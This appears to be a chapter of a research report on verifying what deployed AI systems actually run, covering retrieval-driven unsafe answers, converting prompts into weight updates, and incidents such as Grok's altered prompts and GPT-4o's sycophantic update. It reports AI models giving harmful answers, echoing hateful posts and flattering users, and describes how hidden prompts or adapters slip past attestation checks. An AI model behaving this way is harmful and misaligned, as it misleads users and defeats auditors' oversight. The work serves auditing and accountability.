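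Most of the increase did not come from dangerous documents. By the researchers' count, 94.7% of the sets of five paragraphs contained no harmful answer. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with these safe sets and 31.5% of the time with the rest. Weighting the two rates by how often each kind of set occurred recovers the total:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The safe sets account for about 7.5 of the 9.2 points. In some cases the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as drawing on a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. In others it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents.

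The size of the change depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time with safe documents, compared with 0.3% without retrieval. Gemma 7B seemed to become slightly safer, but it was poor at using documents and also refused 22.2% of harmless questions.

The comparison has a weakness because the prompts with documents also carried a different instruction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic without the answer, and with unrelated articles. The table shows how often the models gave the specific harmful information requested.

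| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure whether the answers were correct. Three AI safety judges separately rated the answers for harm, and every model gave the most harmful answers when it had an article containing the answer. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Qwen was clearly less safe and Phi slightly less so. The finding by An and colleagues that safe documents can make a model less safe therefore holds for some models but not all.

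Unrelated articles gave the safest results, partly because the models often replied that the documents did not contain the answer. An auditor could mistake these replies for safety refusals. A model tested with an index of gardening articles may decline a question about explosives only because the index has nothing on the subject. If the operator later adds an article that contains the answer, the refusals may stop. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore recorded refusals on safety grounds separately from refusals for lack of information, and an auditor should do the same.

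### Attesting an index that changes every day

A fixed set of demonstrations is easy to attest because its hash stays the same until someone edits the text. An index of news, prices or company records may change every day, and its hash changes with it. An auditor who tested the system on Monday and sees a new hash on Tuesday can't tell from the hash whether the operator corrected one spelling mistake or added ten thousand documents.

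The number of changed documents is also a poor guide to the effect, because one new passage among 20 million may appear in every prompt about a particular drug or politician, even if it leaves most prompts unchanged.

A hash of the index lets a verifier check which version the operator used. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu et al., 2026) describes a service that publishes a commitment to every version of its index. Each commitment is built from a Merkle tree over the entries and a hash of the tables used to compress the vectors. If a user disputes a result, the operator produces a zero-knowledge proof that the published search procedure, run on the committed version, returns exactly the passages the user received. The operator can't pass off results from an old version as results from a new one, and the documents stay private. Users still need another way to learn which commitment is current, such as a public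 log.

Such proofs are becoming fast enough for individual requests. Avramov and colleagues built a proof system for HNSW, a widely used search method that follows links between nearby vectors. The system proved a search over one million vectors in 0.8 seconds and a search over 100 million in 2.0 seconds. The proof for one million vectors was 16.5 kB, and a user could check it in 40 milliseconds.

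Neither system shows that the operator built the index fairly. Avramov and colleagues treat the quality of the index as a separate problem. An operator could leave out the links to an unwelcome document, and a correct search of that index would never find it. The proofs also cover only the search. Qiu and colleagues start from the query's vector and do not prove that it came from the user's words. A proof of the search results also does not show that the operator inserted the retrieved passages in the prompt.

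Measured code can hash the finished prompt for each request. The hash depends on the inserted passages, their order and the text around them, so a user who receives the passages can recompute it and confirm what the model was given. But the hash does not show whether the software skipped a more relevant passage, and it gives no information about other users' requests.

Many such records need a structure that prevents later editing. *VCT* (2026) places each question and answer in a Merkle tree. If a user regenerates an answer, the system adds a branch instead of overwriting the old answer. To cover retrieval, the record would also need to include the passages inserted into the prompt.

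An approved source list limits where documents can come from. If the list names websites, as Tinfoil's network rules do, the sites' owners can still change the pages. If the list contains document hashes, the documents' contents can't change, but someone has to approve every new one. *TrustRAG* (2026) proposes a version of this in which validators register and score documents before the service can retrieve them. The service then ranks passages by relevance and credibility.

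Even a careful approval process for documents can't rule out unsafe answers, because An and colleagues found unsafe answers based on documents that were safe by themselves. The auditor therefore has to test the model together with the documents. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a claim based on those tests is bound to the index that was tested, so the auditor needs new evidence when the index changes.

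An operator could supply that evidence by rerunning a standard set of safety questions on each new version and publishing the results next to its hash. This need not take much compute. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used about 74 GPU-hours to test five small models in four conditions, or about 15 GPU-hours per model. However, a fixed set of questions may never cause the system to retrieve the documents that changed, so the operator would need to include questions that do.

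### Whether the prompt is part of the model

A prompt is an input, so changing it does not change the certified weights. A developer might argue that the certified model is therefore unchanged, and that argument is reasonable when users write the whole prompt themselves. If a user pastes in eight pieces of reckless advice and asks the model to continue, the user knows what produced the answer, and an auditor can treat the result as an example of how the model handles difficult requests.

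The objection is weaker when the operator adds the text. Avramov and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for search services, in which the provider controls the index and the search, and the client sees only the results. In a chat service, the user may not see even those. Someone who asks how to make friends in a new country cannot know that the operator put harmful demonstrations ahead of the question. For that person, the system's behavior has changed just as if the operator had loaded an adapter. In some cases, a prompt can even be rewritten as an equivalent change to the weights.

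In the formula *y* = *F*(*W*, *E*, *x*), text in the prompt belongs to *x* or *E* depending on who controls it. Text the user writes or knowingly attaches belongs to *x*, and the auditor's tests should cover a wide range of it. Demonstrations, retrieved documents and system prompts that the operator adds belong to *E*, and the attestation should identify them. Operators of public services have caused incidents by changing system prompts alone.

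Whether demonstrations count as user input or operator-controlled context depends on whose request the attestation is meant to protect. Suppose a travel company adds its own demonstrations to a customer's question before forwarding it to a model provider. The provider may regard the whole text as user input, but to the customer the demonstrations are operator-controlled context. The provider's attestation does not reveal them, just as it does not reveal a system prompt added by an application company's server, so the customer also needs evidence from the travel company.

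Web pages are harder to assign to the user or the operator because usually neither wrote them. The operator still decides whether to fetch pages, from which sites, and how to present them to the model. An attestation can cover the rules for these choices in advance, and a hash for each request can record the page that the model received.

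## Gemma 3: a prompt rewritten as a weight change

For any single token, text placed before the user's request has exactly the same effect as a small change to the model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues proved this for a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in *Learning without training* (2025). Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the proof to newer designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2026) and tested the result on Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models.

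### Deriving the update

In each layer of a transformer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and processes each token's vector separately. The prompt can therefore affect the MLP only by changing the attention output that the MLP receives.

Let *a* be the attention output for a token when the prompt is absent, and *d* the change that the prompt makes, so the output with the prompt is *a* + *d*. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix *W*. To get the same result without the prompt, *W* has to change by some Δ*W* such that

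(*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *d*)

Subtracting *Wa* from both sides leaves Δ*W* *a* = *Wd*. One solution is

Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

where *a*ᵀ is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying this matrix by *a* gives (*Wd*)(*a*ᵀ*a*)/‖*a*‖². Since *a*ᵀ*a* equals ‖*a*‖², the result is *Wd*, as required. The formula works whenever *a* is not zero.

Δ*W* is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. Many other matrices satisfy the equation, but Dherin and colleagues prove that Δ*W* has the smallest norm and has no effect on inputs perpendicular to *a*.

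Suppose *W* is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, *a* = (1, 0) and *d* = (0, 1). With the prompt, the result is *W*(*a* + *d*) = (1, 1). Without it, *Wd* is (0, 1) and ‖*a*‖² is 1, so

Δ*W* = [0; 1][1 0] = [0 0; 1 0]  *W* + Δ*W* = [1 0; 1 1]

Multiplying (1, 0) by the new matrix also gives (1, 1). Merging the adapter in the earlier 2-by-2 example produced this same matrix, so for this token the prompt and that adapter have the same effect.

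Real transformers also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output directly to the layer's output, bypassing the MLP. Removing the prompt removes *d* from this path as well. Dherin and colleagues restore it by adding *d* to the bias at the end of the MLP, which is what a steering vector does. They checked the combined formula on a 10-layer transformer they had trained to predict linear functions from examples. Over 100 test tasks, the layers' outputs in the two computations differed by about 10⁻⁶.

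The server never makes this weight change. It processes the prompt as usual, and the weight change describes a different computation that would give the same output.

The formula also holds for untrained weights and meaningless prompts, because a rank-1 matrix can turn any nonzero vector into any other vector. It therefore does not show that a model learns from examples in a prompt as it does in training. For separate evidence, Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on the same examples they placed in its prompt. Its prediction error fell in a similar way in both cases, and the weight changes from fine-tuning and from the formula pointed in similar directions. The task was again to predict linear functions, which is much simpler than predicting language.

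### Tests on Gemma 3 and Falcon

Models such as Gemma and Llama have no biases, so the update has to restore *d* another way. In Gemma, the MLP's output passes through a normalization step, which normalizes the vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a trained number called its scale. If an entry is *h*ᵢ before its scale is applied and the prompt should add *d*ᵢ, raising the scale by *d*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ adds exactly *d*ᵢ. Gemma's MLP also has two input matrices instead of one, and each gets its own rank-1 update.

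Llama has no normalization at that point, so a rank-1 update to the MLP's last matrix is enough. Goldwaser and colleagues prove that an exact update exists for any design that meets two conditions. Changing the MLP's first weights must be able to offset any change in its input, and changing its last weights must be able to shift its output by any desired vector. Their example of a design that fails the second condition is an MLP that ends in a normalization step with fixed scales. Its output has a maximum size, so it cannot shift by a large enough *d*.

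To cover many layers, the method updates one layer at a time. The first layer starts from the same token vector with or without the prompt, and the updates make its output without the prompt match its output with it. The second layer then receives the same input in both cases, and so on up to the last layer. The software runs the model with the prompt, records every layer's output, and computes the updates that reproduce each recorded output in turn. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) independently extended the original result to later layers and to every position in the text, but according to Goldwaser and colleagues, its version still needs biases.

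The main test prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Four others asked for:

- the meaning of life in 20 words without the letter "e" (the original model ignored this restriction too)
- an explanation of a computer bug for a medieval peasant
- a haiku about three siblings
- a rhyming couplet about absorbing prompts into weights

For every new token, the researchers computed new weight updates that encoded the prompt and all the text generated so far. The updated model received only the latest token. If its predicted next token differed from the original model's, they recorded a mismatch and used the original model's token, so that both models continued from the same text.

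| Model | Number format | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | float32 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | bfloat16 | 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 | bfloat16, with a more stable update | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | bfloat16 | 100% |

Goldwaser and colleagues also compared the logits. They plotted the differences without giving numerical values, and described them as near zero for every prompt in float32.

The mismatches came from rounding. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in inference, keeps only two or three significant digits, and the update to Gemma's scales divides by numbers that may be close to zero. If *h*ᵢ is 0.001, adding 0.5 requires raising the scale by 500, which also multiplies any rounding error in *h*ᵢ by about 500. The stable version makes most of the change in the MLP's last matrix and leaves only a small remainder for the scales. Falcon has no normalization after the MLP, so it did not need this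 correction.

In theory, updating only the last layer could reproduce the whole prompt's effect. This was numerically unreliable in the tests, but spreading the change over several layers had little effect on accuracy.

### A different update for every token

Both *a* and *d* vary from token to token, and so does Δ*W*. In the 2-by-2 example, suppose the same prompt changes a second token's attention output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The matrix that worked for the first token, [1 0; 1 1], leaves (0, 1) unchanged instead of mapping it to (1, 1).

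The matrix [1 1; 1 1] gives the right result for both tokens. But suppose a third token has the attention output (1, 1) and the prompt does not affect it. The matrix should leave (1, 1) unchanged, but it turns it into (2, 2). No other matrix would help, because (1, 1) is the sum of the first two vectors, so any matrix that is right for those two must turn it into (2, 2).

A prompt is not equivalent to one fixed new model. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weight updates at every step, and Dherin and colleagues conclude that, for transformers in general, no single update can represent a prompt exactly.

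An exact and permanent conversion is possible with a simplified form of attention, as *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) shows. In linear attention, the prompt's contribution for a query *q* is

(*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ)*q*

The matrix in parentheses is the same for every query, so the model can store it once in added bias terms. Ordinary attention has no such matrix, because it applies an exponential to each query-key score and then divides by a total that depends on the query.

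A verifier therefore cannot use a single weight hash to identify a model together with its prompt. But the base weights and the text determine every update in the series, so a hash of the weights and a hash of the full text together identify all the updates.

### Patches that work for many requests

An approximate conversion can still be useful. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) computed fixed patches that replace an instruction. They ran Gemma 3 1B on about ten examples of a task, with and without the instruction, and recorded *a* and *d* for each token. One part of the patch is the average of the *d* vectors, which is how contrastive activation addition computes a steering vector. The other is the matrix *M* that minimizes the total squared error between *Ma* and *Wd* across all the recorded tokens.

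| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Matching countries and capitals | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, not exact matches. The arithmetic result is the best of ten training steps, each tested on only 20 new problems, so it may slightly overstate performance.

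A patch also made the model rewrite toxic sentences politely. It cut the share of toxic sentences from 90.5% to 6.2%, while the written instruction cut it to 6.7%. But the patched model's rewrites were less faithful, with a similarity to reference rewrites of 62.2, compared with 68.1 with the instruction.

The accuracy of the dictionary patches depended heavily on how questions were worded. With 32 entries, accuracy was 91% on questions phrased like those used to compute the patch and 42.7% on questions phrased differently. An auditor who knows which instruction a patch replaces therefore still has to test the patched model with varied phrasing, because it may not behave as the prompted model did.

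In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, AI models received 16 worked solutions and had to write a weight update that would make a prompt without them work as well. One update, a fixed rank-1 change to a single MLP matrix, shifted the hidden state in nearly the same direction as a short trigger phrase, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 in every layer it affected.

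*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar result using a different method. Starting a model's answer with certain tokens improved its scores on math tests. The researchers then changed one matrix in the last layer so that the model would usually write those tokens itself. They computed the change from ten problems, and it raised accuracy in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B nearly as much as supplying the tokens did.

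An operator can therefore move an instruction from the prompt into an adapter, where a hash of the declared prompt no longer covers it. Mazzawi and colleagues reduced the patch matrices for their larger dictionaries to rank 40, which is low enough for an ordinary LoRA adapter to hold.

### From a weight update to an added vector

Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026) made the opposite conversion in *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, replacing a weight update with a vector. They had improved RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, at identifying people's professions from short biographies by removing the weakest 10% of the components of one MLP matrix. They then measured how this changed the matrix's output on a set of validation texts, averaged the change over all tokens, and added the average to the same matrix's output in the original model.

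The original model scored 64.5%, and the model with the weight update scored 71.9%. The original weights with the added vector scored between 71.8% and 72.0%, depending on how many texts went into the average. Huang and colleagues call these vectors "steering prompts", but they contain no text and work as steering vectors.

The result covers one update to one model on one task. An average can replace a weight update only when the update's useful effect is about the same for every input.

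### Why unchanged weights can run a changed computation

Two servers could give the same outputs for the same request, apart from rounding, if one ran the tested weights with a hidden prompt and the other had no prompt but applied the equivalent weight updates at each token. A user could not tell them apart, but only the first would pass a check on the weights in use. By storing changes outside the weights, such as in a prompt, an operator can therefore alter the tested computation in many ways and still truthfully say that the weights did not change.

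A user's own question also acts on later tokens like a series of weight updates, so an auditor cannot use the equivalence between prompts and weight changes alone to decide which prompts to object to.

### Fine-tuning that a prompt may not reproduce

Although every prompt corresponds to a series of weight updates, some weight updates may not match any prompt. The vector *d* has to come from the model's attention to actual tokens, whereas fine-tuning can set any of the matrices, including those that control attention, to any values. Trained prefixes, which are more flexible than text, failed to make a small model reverse its sorting order even though full fine-tuning succeeded.

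There are also far fewer prompts than possible weight files. A prompt of 128,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most about 15 bits per token, or 240 kB. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take 14 GB. However, many different weight files behave almost identically, so we cannot use this count to identify a specific behavior that prompts cannot produce.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) directly compares text with a trained soft prompt. The researchers trained the soft prompt to make a student model imitate a teacher trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They measured the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On 200 of the teacher's solutions, the soft prompt reduced the divergence by 86.8%, from 0.225 to 0.030.

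The soft prompt worked mainly by making the student check its intermediate results. After stating a result, the student more often began the next step with a word such as "But" or "Check" instead of moving on. Written instructions to check its work, placed in the same position as the soft prompt, closed no more than 2.1% of the gap. Only a few wordings were tried, so a longer or better-chosen prompt might do more.

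## Prompt and software changes in deployed services

In 2025 and 2026, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain why a public AI product had started to behave differently. The table lists nine changes they described. Of these, only OpenAI's update to GPT-4o would clearly have changed a weight hash. In the table, "serving code" means the software on the machines that run the model, and "system prompt" means the prompt the model actually received.

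| Change | Would a weight hash show it? | Would a measurement of the serving code? | Would a hash of the system prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025: edited prompt | No | Only if it covers the prompt | Yes |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions added by mistake | No | Only if it covers code upstream of the bot | Yes |
| Claude, August 2025: requests sent to the wrong servers | Unknown | Only if customers check which server answered | No |
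| Claude, August 2025: wrong server setting | No | Only if it covers the setting | No |
| Claude, August 2025: faulty choice of tokens | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026: less reasoning by default | No | No | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026: deleted reasoning | No | No | No |
| Claude Code, April 2026: limits on length | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025: further training | Yes | Probably not | No |

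### Grok's prompts

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to users' posts on the social network X. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

Whoever edited Grok's system prompt bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review each change. The company had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

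It is unclear how much of Grok's behavior the May edit explains. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. A dated hash of the prompt in use would have shown whether Grok wrote those replies under the altered prompt, but not whether the prompt caused them.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology reprinted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI attributed the behavior to an update in code upstream of the bot and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

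xAI's update to Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed active for 16 hours. It added instructions that xAI had stopped using. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes them. The lines described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and asked it to "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that they had made Grok go along with hateful posts in the same thread instead of refusing. Liu and colleagues later found that Gemini similarly gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained both harmful text and a cue to imitate it.

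A few days before the incident, Musk had announced an update that would significantly improve Grok, so users had reason to suspect that the weights had changed. If xAI had been publishing an attested hash of the weights, and the hash had stayed the same from July 7 to July 8, that would have supported its explanation.

The published prompts did not reveal the July change. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so the public text could differ from what Grok received. GitHub gives every published version a hash, but the hash identifies only the published files. Measured code could have revealed the change only by hashing the finished prompt, after all the upstream software had added its text.

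Later that month, xAI fixed two problems with Grok 4's web searches by changing the prompts, and posted the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The surname problem could have appeared without any change to the weights, code or prompt, because the meme was new text on the web. Showing the cause would have required a record of the retrieved pages.

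Even the kind of change is unknown for a later incident. In late December 2025, reports that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors led the European Commission to open proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general to demand corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the fix.

### Infrastructure faults in Claude

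In April 2024, some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file had never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that the company had not altered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). A weight hash could have confirmed only that the file had not changed.

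*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping software faults that made Claude worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves its models directly and through Amazon and Google, using Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so an auditor would probably need a separate reference measurement for each.

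From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' services, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

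Each server could have passed attestation, because each may have been running exactly what Anthropic intended for it. A customer could have noticed the fault only by checking which configuration produced each answer. McAllister does not say whether the long-context servers used different weights, so it is unknown whether a weight hash would have differed.

On August 25, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on its TPU servers. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. An attestation measurement would have shown the change only if it covered the setting as well as the program.

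In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next token. This code usually discards the least probable tokens and picks among the rest. After the rewrite, it sometimes discarded the most probable token. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Lyon" 0.06 and "Nice" 0.04. If the code discards "Paris", it picks "Lyon" 60% of the time, even though the weights produced the right probabilities.

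Claude computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one symptom of this mismatch. They removed it in the August 2025 rewrite because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results with some combinations of settings.

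The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic rolled back the change for each model between early and mid-September and switched to an exact method. A measurement of the serving code would have changed with the August rewrite, but also with every harmless release. A hash of the compiler alone would have stayed the same, because the compiler bug predated the rewrite.

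Anthropic had trouble finding the faults for several reasons. Its standard tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether a debugging tool was running. Since each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, users' reports did not point to one cause.

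Anthropic also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. A dated record of configurations could have helped if it had included the routing software. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), described the routing fault on September 9, five weeks after it began.

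Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that customers use. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company was relying on more model evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code.

### Changes in Claude Code

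Two incidents in 2026 also came from software and settings. In January, mismatched settings on Anthropic's servers overloaded some of them and caused errors for about two hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). Users could see those failures directly. The other incident lasted for weeks and was much harder to recognize. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* appeared in April after users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

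- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, but most kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.
- On March 26, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have done this once per session. A bug made it delete everything but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
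- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A wider set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic says its API and the software that runs the models were unaffected, so an attestation of the model servers could have stayed valid and unchanged throughout. All three changes reached the model in Claude Code's requests, as an effort setting, a command to delete earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt. A hash of the system prompt would have covered only the last change, while a record of the whole request would have covered all three.

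Anthropic missed the problems partly because many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Another change, to how the program displays reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public build.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 saved session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Users can detect a change from session files even when the server's attestation stays the same, but they cannot determine from those files alone whether the prompt or the weights changed.

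Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. These controls depend on Anthropic's staff, and outsiders would need a hash or copy of the prompt in use to confirm that Anthropic tested it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known case did come from training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

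OpenAI's tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The service went through at least three configurations in five days:

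| Dates in April 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 24th | Old | Old |
| 25th to 27th | New | Old |
| Late on the 27th | New | Changed to reduce the sycophancy |
| After a rollback that began on the 28th | Old | Not stated |

A weight hash would have revealed the update, unless OpenAI stored the training changes in a separate adapter, which nothing in its account suggests. The hash would also have confirmed the rollback by returning to its earlier value, but it would not have detected the emergency change to the system prompt. OpenAI does not say whether it kept that change after the rollback, so an auditor can't conclude that the whole system returned to its earlier state. The rollback took about 24 hours, during which different users may have reached different weights under the same model name.

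A new hash would not have shown that this update was worse than others. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and each would have changed the hash because all involved further training. An auditor who retested the model after every change would still have needed a test for sycophancy.

### OpenAI's system fingerprint

Each answer from OpenAI's older API comes with a short identifier, in a field called system_fingerprint, that seems suited to this problem. OpenAI says this value identifies the configuration that served the request, and tells developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed.

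Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 values for six model names, or 11,600 per name. Four of the names include a date and should refer to a fixed version of the model. Each measurement was a set of 100 identical requests, sent at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. All requests came from the same account and internet address, so any variation had to come from OpenAI.

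| Model name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the most stable model name, two answers drawn at random from the two months would have the same value at most about 19% of the time. An auditor who recorded one value during a test would therefore usually see a different one later, even with the same request and dated model name.

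The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so the values are not random. This overlap fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. The gpt-4.1 names overlapped similarly. The other two GPT-4o versions shared no values with any other name.

OpenAI has not documented exactly what the field covers, so a new value could reflect new weights, a routine software release or a different group of machines. The results therefore do not show that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times, or that the models' behavior changed at all. A company that runs one model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does, could produce many values without intending to change the model's behavior. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to configurations that differ materially, and the values alone cannot establish that. Comparing the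 answers that came with each value would give some evidence, although two configurations could agree on one test prompt and differ on others.

A repeated value is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because OpenAI alone decides what affects the field and does not back it with an attestation. If the field did not reflect the system prompt, its value could have stayed the same when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on April 27. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

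## Signing the adapter, prompt and output along with the weights

OpenAI did not document what its fingerprint field covered or back it with an attestation, so the field was of little use to an auditor. A server in a trusted execution environment can instead sign a stated list of items for each answer. The auditor can then check whether the list includes the adapter and the system prompt as well as the weights.

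### Input, model and output

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, proposed an early version that covers three items. Their program runs a model inside Intel's SGX environment and produces

Sign(*H*(*M*), *H*(*I*), *H*(*O*))

where *M* is the model, *I* the input, *O* the output and *H* a hash function. Laminator can also sign a statement that links the same model hash to an accuracy score on a test set. A verifier who holds both signatures can conclude that the output came from a model with that accuracy.

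Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. A classifier that estimates whether a face belongs to someone under 30 has no system prompt, so the three hashes and the measured code cover nearly everything that affects its answer. But a language model's input comes from several sources, and the signature's usefulness depends on which of them the input hash covers.

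*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. Its signature for a single answer covers the query, model, tokenizer and response, and for a conversation it also covers the earlier turns. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes signing hashes of the weights, request and output, along with the model's name, the time and a counter. Neither format has a separate entry for a system prompt or an adapter. If the server hashes only the user's request and then adds hidden instructions, every signed value is accurate, but the user does not learn of the instructions.

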